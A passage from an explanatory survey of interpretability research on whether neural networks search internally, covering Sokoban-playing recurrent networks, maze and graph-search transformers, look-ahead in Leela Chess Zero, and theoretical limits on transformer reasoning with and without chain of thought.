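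A linear probe with 160 weights could decode either fact from one layer's 32 activations for a single square. These probes did far better than probes trained on the raw input. Adding the activations for the eight surrounding squares hardly improved them, which suggests that the network stores its plan square by square.

When Bush and colleagues drew the readings on the board as arrows, most of the arrows joined into paths from boxes to targets, though some plans had gaps. From tick to tick, paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at once. The researchers compare this to bidirectional search, in which two searches start from opposite ends and meet in the middle. On an open grid, 221 squares lie within ten steps of a box. If the target is ten steps away, searching five steps from each end covers about half as many squares, 61 around the box and 61 around the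 target.

In some levels, an obvious but impossible path appeared first, and a longer one that worked then replaced it. In others, a box's path switched to a different target. Bush and colleagues take such cases as signs that the network evaluates its plans. This evidence consists of examples, so it is weaker than their evidence that the plans exist. When they made the network stand still for five steps, which gave it fifteen extra ticks, the arrows predicted its later moves better as the ticks went by.

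To test whether the plans affected behaviour, they built levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally took the short one. At each square on the short route, they added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations, and at the start of the long route they added the weights for the right direction. An intervention succeeded only if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made the same changes using random weights of similar size. There were 200 levels for the player's route and 200 for a box's route. The success rates were:

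| Layer changed | Player's route | Same, random weights | Box's route | Same, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probes had therefore found something the network uses, although the effect on boxes was modest in the first layer. Results for random weights varied widely from one set to another.

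Plans and the benefit of thinking time also appeared together during training. Over the first 50 million moves, versions of the network with more readable plans tended to solve more extra levels when given five steps to think.

### Pacing before the first push

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained another DRC and tested similar probes on hard levels, which a greedy player can't solve. Their probe for box directions predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 steps in advance. Their attempts to change a box's direction worked 49% of the time on average. Many of the changes would have trapped the box, and the network tended not to make those pushes. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked, the figure rose to 82.5%. For the player's own directions, the figure was only 20.7%,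 so the plan seems to consist mainly of the boxes' paths.

The network also sometimes walks in a circle before touching a box. Each step incurs a penalty of 0.1, but the extra steps give the network more ticks of computation before a push it can't undo.

Training might encourage this pacing because a few extra steps reduce the score much less than failing a level does. Each box placed earns 1 point, finishing the level earns another 10, and each step loses 0.1. On a level with four boxes, a network that finishes in 30 steps scores 4 + 10 − 3 = 11, while one that traps its last box and wanders until the 120-step limit scores 3 − 12 = −9. Six steps of pacing reduce the score for a success to 10.4 and leave the score for a failure unchanged. If the network would otherwise solve 70% of such levels, pacing increases its average score once it raises the success rate above about 72%.

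Several tests indicate that most pacing serves this purpose. The network's plan was less accurate than usual when it began a circle, and the plan improved about 60% faster during circles than at comparable moments outside them. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the network stand still for six steps at the start, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. They also retrained the network with an option to stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller the penalty, the more the network stood still instead of circling, while the total number of steps it spent on the two stayed about the same.

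Extra thinking time mainly prevented greedy mistakes. The network solved some levels only when it had six steps to think. Without those steps, it put its first box on a target about four steps too early on these levels. The network had learned when to delay, largely in line with the value of computation, but it did not always delay long enough.

### Rival routes

A reader of *Pacing outside the box*, the researchers' plain-language account, asked whether the network was really using the extra time to search. It might just be extracting more complicated features of the current position, as a deeper network without recurrence could. In the 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues also leaned against the search interpretation. They found no representation of how good each plan was, and the amount of thinking a level needed didn't track how many positions an A* search had to examine. They concluded,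 with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and pick the best. Bush and colleagues had interpreted similar evidence as search.

The follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* by Taufeeque, Adrià Garriga-Alonso and two others, largely explains the disagreement. They found that the plan can be read without a probe, because many of the network's channels, each of which holds one number per square, directly represent a direction of movement. A high value in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. When the researchers repeatedly erased the values stored in the 59 path channels, the success rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%.

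The learned weights extend a path by raising the value on the next square in its direction. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along the path and erase its last few steps. This is a form of backtracking that lets another path take over. Separate long-term channels store moves that a box will make later, so the paths of two boxes can cross without interfering.

The clearest evidence that a network chooses between alternatives comes from a level in which a box can reach its target by going down then right, or right then down. The network at first represents both paths with similar strength. Each direction suppresses the other on the box's square, so soon only the slightly stronger one remains. When the researchers removed the connections that cause this suppression, both paths stayed active. They found the same mechanism in four other networks trained from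 different random starting points.

The network compares routes crudely, without a separate score for the length of each. It usually picks the shorter route because the weights extend each route by only a few squares per tick, so a short one connects the box to its target first. The value that marks a route also serves as its rating, which may be why the earlier attempt to find a separate rating failed.

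The network thus represents more than one route, and their strengths determine which one it follows. That meets the definition of internal search, at least for a single box. It is less clear whether the network compares whole solutions, such as different orders for moving the boxes. The researchers also call it a mesa-optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, which is more debatable because it depends on whether values spread along a path count as an explicitly represented objective.

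The 2024 network solved long zigzag levels up to 15 by 15 but failed on larger ones, however much thinking time it had. In the later work, a network trained on 10-by-10 boards solved a 40-by-40 level after its path-extending weights were multiplied by 1.4, which kept long paths from fading.

### A map of the maze

Sokoban networks receive a picture of the board, but the transformers that Michael Ivanitskiy and colleagues trained on mazes received only text. The text listed which squares connect, then gave a start and an end, and the networks had to write out the path from one to the other. Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, credit this work with finding an internal map of the maze. According to *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026), networks of this kind can gather the maze's connections into the activations at a single position in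 the text, and some of their attention heads link neighbouring squares.

In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024), Alex Spies and colleagues tested whether such networks use the map. They used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features, only a few of which are active at a time, and found features that represent the maze's connections. Some of their networks failed when the list of connections was longer than any in training. But when the researchers switched on the features for extra connections without lengthening the text, these networks behaved as though the connections were there.

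A map is useful for search, but a network can have one without searching. It could move to whichever connected square is nearest the exit, without ever tracing a second passage. Even Vendrov made an exception for randomly generated mazes, where a network might learn to search, but the evidence from these transformers shows only that they have a map.

### Learning when to imagine a route

*A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar, 2024) describes a maze task in which thinking uses time that a player could spend moving. The maze is a four-by-four grid whose edges wrap around, so a player who leaves on one side comes back on the other. In each 20-second episode, the player must find a hidden goal and then return to it as often as possible from random starting points. The walls and the goal change between episodes. The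 researchers trained small recurrent networks on eight million episodes and compared them with 94 people.

At every turn, a network could either move, which took 400 milliseconds, or imagine a route of up to eight steps, which took 120 milliseconds. It used its own policy to choose the imagined moves and predicted their results itself. It then received the imagined route as an extra input, along with whether the route had reached the goal.

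Imagining a route takes 0.3 times as long as making a move. If a wrong turn wastes two moves, one out and one back, imagining a route is worthwhile when it prevents a wrong turn more than 15% of the time. Near the goal, where the way is obvious, it will rarely prevent one.

The trained networks imagined a route on about 30% of their turns. They did this more when they were far from the goal and at the start of each new attempt, which is also when people thought longest. The researchers built in the ability to imagine a route, but the networks learned during training when to use it, so the system mixes internal and external search. A single imagined route is only look-ahead, but after a bad one a network can imagine another before it moves.

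Jensen and colleagues also compared the imagined routes with recordings from the hippocampus of rats in a similar maze and found a close resemblance. An investigator can read each of the network's imagined routes exactly, instead of inferring it from the activity of brain cells. The resemblance makes it more plausible that rats use such sequences to choose a path, but does not prove it.

### How a transformer learns to search a graph

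Saparov and colleagues chose a task that requires little besides search. A network receives a list of one-way arrows between numbered points, a start and a goal, and must name the next point on a path to the goal. For example, the arrows might be 4→1, 8→3, 3→6, 8→4 and 2→3, with the start at 8 and the goal at 6. The arrows from 8 lead to 3 and 4, and only 3 leads to 6, so the answer is 3.

The researchers measured difficulty by look-ahead, roughly the number of steps that a network must follow before it can tell the right branch from the wrong ones. In graphs with randomly placed arrows, one or two steps are usually enough. They therefore also built a "balanced" set, in which every look-ahead is equally common and simple shortcuts don't give the answer. A third set consisted of stars, with separate chains leading out from the start. They trained six-layer transformers on 883 million examples,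 using graphs of up to 41 points, and tested them on new graphs:

| Training graphs | Random graphs | Look-ahead 4 | Look-ahead 5 | Look-ahead 12 | Look-ahead 16 | Look-ahead 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 99% | 93% | 26% | 40% | 50% | 49% |
| Stars | 65% | 99% | 100% | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Balanced | 99% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Balanced, look-ahead up to 12 | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 67% | 49% |

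The network trained on random graphs was almost perfect on graphs like those it had seen, but its accuracy fell sharply when it had to look five steps ahead. Its recovery to about 50% at longer lookaheads isn't evidence of skill. At 20 steps, guessing is right half the time, because a graph of 41 points has room for only two branches of that length from the start.

Saparov and colleagues then traced which attention operations mattered for individual answers. The networks kept a set of reachable points for every point in the graph, and each layer merged sets together. Take a start S with two branches, S→A→B→C→G and S→X→Y→Z→W, where G is the goal. The sets grow as follows:

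| Point | Set after layer 1 | Set after layer 2 | Set after layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | B, C | B, C, G |
| B | C | C, G | C, G |
| C | G | G | G |
| X | Y | Y, Z | Y, Z, W |
| Y | Z | Z, W | Z, W |
| Z | W | W | W |

In layer 2, the network adds B's set to A's set, which brings in C. In layer 3, it adds the set belonging to C, the furthest point in A's set, which brings in G. A's set now contains the goal and X's doesn't, so the network should answer A. The distance covered can double with each layer, from one step to two, four and eight, so six layers could in principle cover 32 steps. A network can also work backwards by storing, for each point, the points that lead to it.

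NicholasKees and janus had expected deep search to be hard for transformers because their layers don't share weights. Merging sets partly avoids this problem, since the network processes all the points in parallel and needs few sequential steps. The search is unusual because it works out what is reachable from every point, including points irrelevant to the question. But it does look ahead along each branch, and the answer depends on whether a branch reaches the goal.

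The researchers found this algorithm in at least 92% of the examples they examined from the network trained on the full balanced set, compared with 5% or fewer from an untrained network. The trained network might also use other methods. The networks didn't always merge the largest sets available, and training didn't reward them for doing so, because six layers were more than the training graphs required. That helps explain why the network trained on look-aheads up to 12 could handle 13 and 14 but not much longer ones.

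### Larger graphs

On the same task, training can fail to find a method that a network could carry out. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers from 14 random initialisations at each of several graph sizes, up to 50 points. As the graphs grew, the share of networks that learned the task fell almost to zero, even though merging sets would need few extra layers for the larger graphs. Making the networks larger didn't help. On graphs of up to 31 points, networks with 0.9 million to 60.4 million weights showed no clear relation between size and the amount of training needed.

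Writing out intermediate steps didn't solve the problem either. In one version, the network received the path of a depth-first search so far and had to predict the next point. This kind of search follows one branch to its end before backing up to try another. Three layers were enough to learn the task at every graph size tested, but the networks still struggled more as the graphs grew. Larger networks learned from fewer examples but used more computation in total.

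The researchers suggest that training on easier graphs first might help, as might looped transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly. Both ideas have some support from Sokoban, where a large and varied set of levels helped training and the network can extend a path repeatedly using the same recurrent weights. But the two tasks differ in many other ways, and no experiment has yet trained a DRC and a transformer on the same mazes to see which learns to search.

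## What has been found inside networks trained on chess

A network has few ways to solve Saparov and colleagues' graph task without searching. In chess, a little look-ahead helps and opponents punish mistakes, but a network can also play well by recognising familiar kinds of position.

Most of the research concerns Leela Chess Zero, whose policy network has 15 layers and 109 million weights. Like AlphaZero's, the network learned to imitate the results of tree searches and is normally used to guide a tree search, but it can also choose a move alone in one forward pass. A bot that plays the moves chosen by a slightly smaller version has reached ratings above 2600 on Lichess. The network is convenient to inspect because it is a transformer with a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares.

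### A checkmate two plies away

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested whether the network represents particular future moves and uses them to choose the present one. In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to the square g6, and Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn. White's rook then moves from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate. The rook reaches h4 only on the third ply, so if the network needs information stored on h4 to choose the knight move, it is probably taking the rook's later move into account.

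The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning first move. They kept those where Leela gave every correct move by the player a probability of at least 50%, while a much weaker network gave none of them more than 10%. The opponent's reply also had to be easy for the weaker network to predict, so that there was only one line of play to look for. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5%. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the player's first move, usually because the player had sacrificed a piece there, compared with 47% in the original collection.

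For each puzzle, the researchers made a copy of the position with one small change, such as an extra pawn. They chose changes that spoiled the winning move according to Leela but hardly affected the weaker network's choice. While Leela processed the original position, they replaced the activations on one square in one layer with those from the altered copy. If the winning move became much less likely, the original activations on that square had held information Leela needed.

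In the example, the altered square was h6, and replacing the activations there mattered most in the early layers. The square h4, where the rook will give checkmate, became important in the middle layers, and g6, where the knight is about to move, became important in the late layers.

The same pattern appeared across the whole set. Jenner and colleagues measured the effects in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct move. Replacing the activations on the third ply's destination in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Replacing those on the most important other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, lowered the log odds by an average of 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to about 37%.

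### How information gets from h4 to g6

Attention heads carry information between squares. Each head has 4,096 weights, one for every pair of squares. One head in the twelfth layer affected the answers far more than any other. In 29.8% of the puzzles, its largest weight carried information from the destination square of the third ply to that of the first (from h4 to g6 in the example).

Setting that single weight to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A drop of 1.5 takes a probability of 50% down to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. Jenner and colleagues describe this head as moving information "backward in time", from a later move to the present decision.

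Other heads seem to work out what a future move would achieve. The researchers found 22 heads whose weights follow the way a knight moves, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. When the third ply was a rook move, they stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of the rook's destination, except back to the square it came from. The network could still represent the move but had more difficulty using its consequences. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or a random square, had little effect. The test used only puzzles whose solutions continued beyond the third ply, so that the third ply had consequences to work out.

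Finally, the researchers trained a probe to find the third ply's destination. It takes the first move's destination *t* from the network's output and gives each square *y* a score of

h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h_t + c

where h_y and h_t are the activations on the two squares, and U, V and c are learned. An attention head calculates its weights in much the same way. The probe's accuracy peaked at 92% after layer 12, compared with 15% on a network with random weights. The paper's abstract describes this as predicting the best move two turns ahead, but the figure is for the square where the piece lands. It also applies only to puzzles that Leela had solved and that had one clear continuation.

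The evidence for look-ahead is strong on these puzzles because the probe and the interventions identify the same squares. But because the puzzles were selected, we can't tell from them how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary games. The effects were weaker in the 17% of puzzles where the opponent's reply went to a different square from the player's first move. In an interview with Filan (2024), *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner said that some of the selected puzzles showed essentially no effect. He had explanations for the ones he examined, but conceded that these might not convince readers. The team also had no equivalent of the Sokoban experiments in which researchers edited a network's plan and the network followed the new one. Removing the probe's direction from the activations often made Leela play worse, but random changes did too.

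### Seven plies and two lines of play

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) applied the same methods to longer solutions. It reports look-ahead of up to seven moves, counting both players' moves and starting with the one the network is about to make. The seventh move is therefore the network's own fourth, six plies after its first.

The evidence for the fifth ply is fairly good. Replacing the activations on its destination square affected the first move in most types of puzzle, though by very different amounts. The effect was strongest when the player sacrificed two pieces in a row and then moved somewhere else. It almost disappeared when the fifth ply captured a piece that had just arrived on a new square. For the seventh ply, the probe's accuracy was low, though still better than on a random network. Cruz considers this depth close to the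 limit of the network's look-ahead.

The head that Jenner and colleagues had found also mattered for these later moves. It responded to a sacrifice followed by a move elsewhere, whether that sequence began on the first, third or fifth ply. So the network seems to reuse some components for moves at different distances ahead. But this head mattered more before checkmates, while another head was more active in positions without checkmate. Cruz doesn't claim to know whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

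Cruz also tested whether Leela compares lines, using 609 puzzles in which two first moves were about equally good and Leela gave each a probability of around half. Interfering with the destination of one first move made the other more likely. That alone is weak evidence of comparison, because probabilities must add up to 100%, so lowering one raises the others. Suppose two moves have 45% each and all the others share 10%. If an intervention cuts the second move's weight to a fifth, the first rises to about 70%, even though the network's evaluation of it hasn't changed.

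The results for later squares are more informative. Interfering with a square that one line reaches only on its third ply often made the other line's first move more likely, so the network seems to use later moves from both lines when it chooses. These effects were smaller than those in puzzles with a single solution, and Cruz had picked positions where Leela already favoured two moves about equally.

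*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reports that a network uses more of its layers when it is set to play at a higher skill level, with its weights unchanged. The paper compares this to van Opheusden and colleagues' finding that people plan further ahead as they improve. The comparison is loose, since using more layers need not mean looking further ahead.

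### The case for stored patterns

A reader of Jenner's post about the project, also called *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, disputed even the claim of look-ahead. The reader suspected that Leela recognises patterns that span several moves. For example, the network could learn that a knight move to g6 is often good when the king is on h8, another piece covers g8, and a rook or queen can reach the edge of the board. Information on h4 would then matter because the pattern includes a rook that can get there, and the network would not need to follow the moves in order.

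In September 2024, the same critic published a test based on composed chess problems, which don't resemble positions from real games. The critic removed problems with invented rules, incorrect solutions or more than one winning move, which left 1,895. White could win all of them, and 1,274 were forced checkmates in fewer than ten moves. The network chose the right first move in just over half.

The critic argued that a network that found these moves by calculating would do worse on longer checkmates, but this network solved the longer ones more often. If it had calculated the checkmate, it should also have given White a high chance of winning. Its value output gave White only about a 40% chance on the checkmates it solved, regardless of length, and about 30% on those it missed. Even on problems it solved, the estimate fell to around zero when White had far fewer pieces.

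The evidence about problem length is weaker, because composers often give short problems more surprising first moves, as the critic acknowledged. The network's low confidence is harder to explain if it had found a forced win. But the critic accepted that the results also fit a network that mostly recognises patterns and occasionally looks ahead.

Jenner replied that the problems were probably so hard that Leela often found a natural-looking first move without calculating the later moves that made it work. His team had tried to avoid such cases by removing puzzles that the weaker network could solve. The critic had considered doing the same, but expected people to object that this would select problems on which networks fail.

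The two disagreed less than their titles suggest. Jenner thought it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength, and expected most of its weights to store knowledge and patterns. The critic proposed retraining Leela on helpmates, problems in which both sides cooperate to reach checkmate, because a general look-ahead procedure should transfer to them better than stored patterns would. Jenner expected Leela to learn helpmates faster than a new network could, but mostly for reasons closer to pattern recognition. They found no experiment for which their predictions clearly differed.

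### Solutions that disappear in the last layer

Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that Leela solved. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, looked at what happens when it fails. To see what move Leela would play if it stopped at a given layer, they switched off the contributions of all later layers and read the move from the network's output. In many puzzles, the move was correct at an intermediate layer but wrong at the final layer. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles.

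A network whose preferences change from layer to layer will sometimes favour the right move by chance. To check for this, the earlier tests were repeated on 8,648 forgotten puzzles, selected by the same standards Jenner and colleagues used. The third ply's destination was again unusually important. Setting the single attention weight to zero again reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. The probe found the third ply's destination with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move was still ahead just before the last stage of the last layer.

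The moves that replaced the forgotten solutions were usually cautious. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, 57% of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the solutions to puzzles the network solved. To measure caution, Sandmann and colleagues took features such as king safety from an older version of Stockfish and calculated how each layer's preferred moves would change them. The late layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the player's king and reduced the opponent's threats.

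Altering the activations in layer 13 to weaken the preference for reducing the opponent's threats recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. In the general set, the altered network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved, raising the success rate from 88.6% to 92.4%. It also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had previously solved, compared with 62.4% of the forgotten ones. Part of the gain therefore probably comes from making the network more aggressive on puzzles that reward aggression. But the larger gain on forgotten puzzles supports the idea that caution had been overriding solutions the network already had.

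When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces Leela's training targets, it gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average, so the network was not trained to make these mistakes. They suggest that caution is right in most training positions, and that the network also applies it to rare positions where it is wrong.

A network can work out a winning line and still play a different move, so failing a puzzle doesn't show that it didn't look ahead.

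### Unfamiliar pieces, starting positions and rules

If a network has learned a general procedure, it should cope with positions unlike those in its training data, whereas stored patterns may not fit them. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested this with a 270-million-weight transformer that learned to predict Stockfish's preferred moves. They removed every position from its training data that can arise only when a pawn reaches the far side and becomes another piece, such as a position with three white queens. They then tested it on those positions and on stranger ones:

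| Positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with unfamiliar sets of pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Positions with too many pieces of one kind | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Shuffled starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Artificial boards with up to 15 knights | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network had clearly learned how the pieces move, since nothing outside it prevented illegal moves. It was less reliable at choosing good moves, although the difference is smaller than the last column suggests. A starting position has several good moves, whereas most puzzles have one, so a sensible move from a starting position may still differ from Stockfish's.

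The network's success on unfamiliar puzzles is weak evidence of look-ahead. An extra queen elsewhere on the board may leave a familiar tactical pattern intact, and the network could recognise that pattern without considering any future moves.

The model's weaknesses are clearer in whole games. Mészáros and colleagues entered it in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, levels 0 to 4. In ordinary chess, it finished between levels 2 and 3. In Chess960, which shuffles the starting positions of the back-row pieces, it finished between levels 0 and 1. In Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, it came last against a version of Stockfish built for chess variants. It still won 76 of its 250 games as Black, even though Black has to capture every pawn instead of giving checkmate.

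Chess960 is a fair test of the difference between stored knowledge and search, because it changes only the starting position, so a search program can examine moves just as before. Ruoss and colleagues had earlier found a similar weakness in their 9-million-weight network, which had a rating of 2054 in ordinary fast games on Lichess but only 1539 in Chess960 against other programs. Mészáros and colleagues' network played people and programs on Lichess and had about the same rating in both games, 1550 and 1571. They suggest that people also rely on memorised openings and so lose some strength when the pieces start elsewhere.

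*Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers*, a 2026 conference abstract that appears to describe the same study, is worded more cautiously than the original title. It describes the network's reasoning about rules as robust and its strategic reasoning as "more limited". None of these tests examined the network's internals, so they don't show whether it looked ahead and failed or never looked ahead.

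### One line or several

The experiments on Leela support the view that the network looks ahead along one line, at least in tactical positions with a clear solution. The critic's account, based on pattern recognition, can still explain much of this, but its patterns must specify where pieces will go several plies later and share machinery across different numbers of plies. The difference between recognising such patterns and looking ahead is then partly a matter of how general the machinery is.

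The evidence that Leela compares several lines is much weaker. Jenner points out in his post that a network could look ahead without searching, by examining one promising line and falling back on a move that looks safe if that line fails. He strongly suspects that Leela sometimes compares lines, but expects any such search to be specific to chess, perhaps with no explicit representation of winning as a goal. If so, it would be search in Vendrov's sense but not in Wentworth's, and Leela would not be a mesa-optimizer as Hubinger and colleagues define the term.

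Besides Cruz's results, the evidence that Leela compares alternative moves includes an unpublished test that Jenner described to Filan. In a few positions, either of two first moves led to checkmate. When Jenner's team interfered with one, Leela's estimate of its winning chances stayed high. When they interfered with both, the estimate fell by more than the two separate effects combined. This suggests that the estimate reflected the fact that either move was enough to win. The team set up these positions by hand and did not follow the test with a systematic experiment.

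Filan suggested a more decisive version. Suppose a knight sacrifice and a rook sacrifice both lead to checkmate, and a quiet move is safe but doesn't win. An experimenter would interfere only with the end of the knight's line, so that Leela no longer represents the checkmate there. If Leela examines one line and otherwise plays safe, it should switch to the quiet move. If it compares lines, it should switch to the rook sacrifice. Interfering with the end of the rook's line as well should then make it play the quiet move.

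Interpreting a switch to another move requires knowing the starting probabilities. Suppose they are 60% for the knight, 25% for the quiet move and 15% for the rook. If the intervention only removes the knight move, the quiet move rises to 62.5% and the rook to 37.5%, so the network would play the quiet move. A switch to the rook would mean that the failure of the knight line had changed how the network rated the rook line. A switch to the quiet move would be less informative, because the network might have compared all three and misjudged the rook.

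Even a switch to the rook could come from two competing stored patterns. Researchers could test this by training a new network without any examples of one kind of sacrifice, as Mészáros and colleagues did with promoted pieces, and then repeating the experiment on positions that require that sacrifice. If the network still switched between lines, and the same attention heads carried the information, memorised examples of that sacrifice could not explain the switch.

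## Language models: search within one step and search in written reasoning

Leela must choose a move within a single forward pass, but a language model can write down part of its working and use it in later passes. It can therefore search both within a pass and in its chain of thought, the text it writes between the question and the answer. Search in a chain of thought falls between internal and external search, because the model itself proposes and rates the candidates but writes them out in text that anyone can read.

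### How much fits into one pass

Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and run one forward pass for each token they write. The number of layers limits how many sequential steps fit into a pass. A longer question lets the model do more calculations in parallel but doesn't raise that limit.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) turned this observation into a theorem in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*. They assumed that the numbers inside a transformer have a precision of about log n bits for an input of n tokens, just enough to record a position in the text. Such a transformer can solve only problems in the class uniform TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed depth and a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. Each gate checks whether at least, or at most, a certain number of its inputs are 1. "Uniform" means that a simple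 program can generate the circuit for every input length.

Several problems that seem to call for search probably lie outside TC⁰, including deciding whether a path leads from one point to another in a graph of one-way arrows, finding true-or-false values that satisfy a set of logical conditions, and planning in general. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) point out in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that these results are conditional, because nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than the class of all problems with fast algorithms. In 2024, Lijie Chen and colleagues proved a limit that does not rely on such an unproven assumption, for a task that applies a series of functions one after another.

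The theorem concerns inputs of growing length, so it doesn't settle what a model can do with short ones. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) calculated how long an input a model of a given depth can handle on two tasks. One is deciding whether two points in a graph are connected. The other is recognising a regular language, which means tracking the state of a simple machine while reading a string, for instance whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even.

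| Layers | Longest string | Largest graph |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 107 tokens | 128 points |
| 80 | about 440,000 tokens | about 2.1 billion points |

By these figures, doubling the string's length requires four more layers, and doubling the graph's size requires two. A model of ordinary depth therefore has enough layers to search any graph that a person would draw by hand. But the figures assume ideal weights, and the transformers trained on graphs often failed to learn the task even when the graphs had only 50 points. For regular languages, by contrast, the depth that networks needed in practice closely matched the calculated depth.

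The layout of a question also affects how much search a model can do in one forward pass. If eight candidates are at different positions in the text, the model can rate them all in parallel with the same weights. At a single position, it can't run several candidates through the same weights, so it needs eight copies of the rating calculation.

An informal experiment with GPT-4-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, fits this account. Each candidate was a short list of digits with a number marking one of them, and the model had to name the candidate whose marked digit was largest. It did best when it could reason in writing. When it had to answer at once, it did much better if the instructions came before the candidates, so that it could rate each one while reading it. But with the instructions last, it also had trouble finding the marked digit of a single candidate, so its failure may have had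 little to do with comparing candidates.

### What written tokens add

Each token a model writes is chosen from the top layer's output and fed back into the bottom layer. A 32-layer model that writes 100 tokens before it answers can therefore carry out up to 32 × 101 = 3,232 layers of calculation in a row. But the lower layers receive only the token from the top layer, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most about 17 bits.

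*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that how much written reasoning helps depends on how the number of written tokens grows with the length n of the question.

| Written tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to n | Every regular language, but nothing that needs much more than n² time |
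| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems with polynomial-time algorithms |

The second row comes from the survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta; the 2023 paper had proved a slightly weaker limit. The general result is

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²)

where the right-hand side leaves out logarithmic factors. CoT(t) is the set of yes-or-no problems that some transformer can solve by writing about t tokens. TIME(t) is the set that a Turing machine, the standard formal model of a computer, can solve in about t steps. So a transformer can carry out any step-by-step procedure, including a tree search, by writing about one token per step.

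The whole result assumes precision that grows with the logarithm of the text's length. The left half also assumes that attention divides evenly among the highest-scoring earlier positions and the transformer can normalise selected parts of its activations separately. Real models only approximate these conditions. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion with constant precision, showing that T written tokens are enough to compute anything a circuit with T gates can.

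However much a model already writes, enough additional reasoning lets it solve more problems. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* that for any reasonable budget r(n) of at least n tokens, and any ε above zero, CoT(r(n)) is strictly smaller than CoT(r(n)^(1+ε)). For example, some problem can be solved with n^1.1 tokens but not with any fixed multiple of n. The proof shows that such problems exist but doesn't identify a familiar one.

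In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) worked out how much written reasoning a transformer needs for familiar problems, assuming that each attention head can attend to only one position. Deciding whether all the bits in a string are 1 takes no written reasoning, because a single head can attend to a 0 if there is one. Deciding whether the number of 1s is even takes a number of tokens proportional to the length of the string. The obvious method, writing whether the count so far is odd or even after each bit, is therefore close to the best possible.

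The same holds for finding a path through a graph. In the worst case, the written reasoning must have a length proportional to E log V, where E is the number of arrows and V the number of points, and writing out a breadth-first search takes only that length. In an experiment on graphs of 5 to 35 points, transformers that wrote out this search answered perfectly, while those that answered at once did better than chance only on very small graphs.

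For the odd-or-even task, the content of the written reasoning mattered as well as its length. Amiri and colleagues proved that a model writing only dots before its answer would need more of them than any fixed power of n. Dots give a model more positions to calculate in, but they don't carry a result from the top layer back to the bottom.

In 2021, before most of this theory existed, Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model with six billion weights on school arithmetic problems. Its accuracy fell from 20.6% to 5.2% when it had to answer without intermediate steps, according to *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026).

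### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

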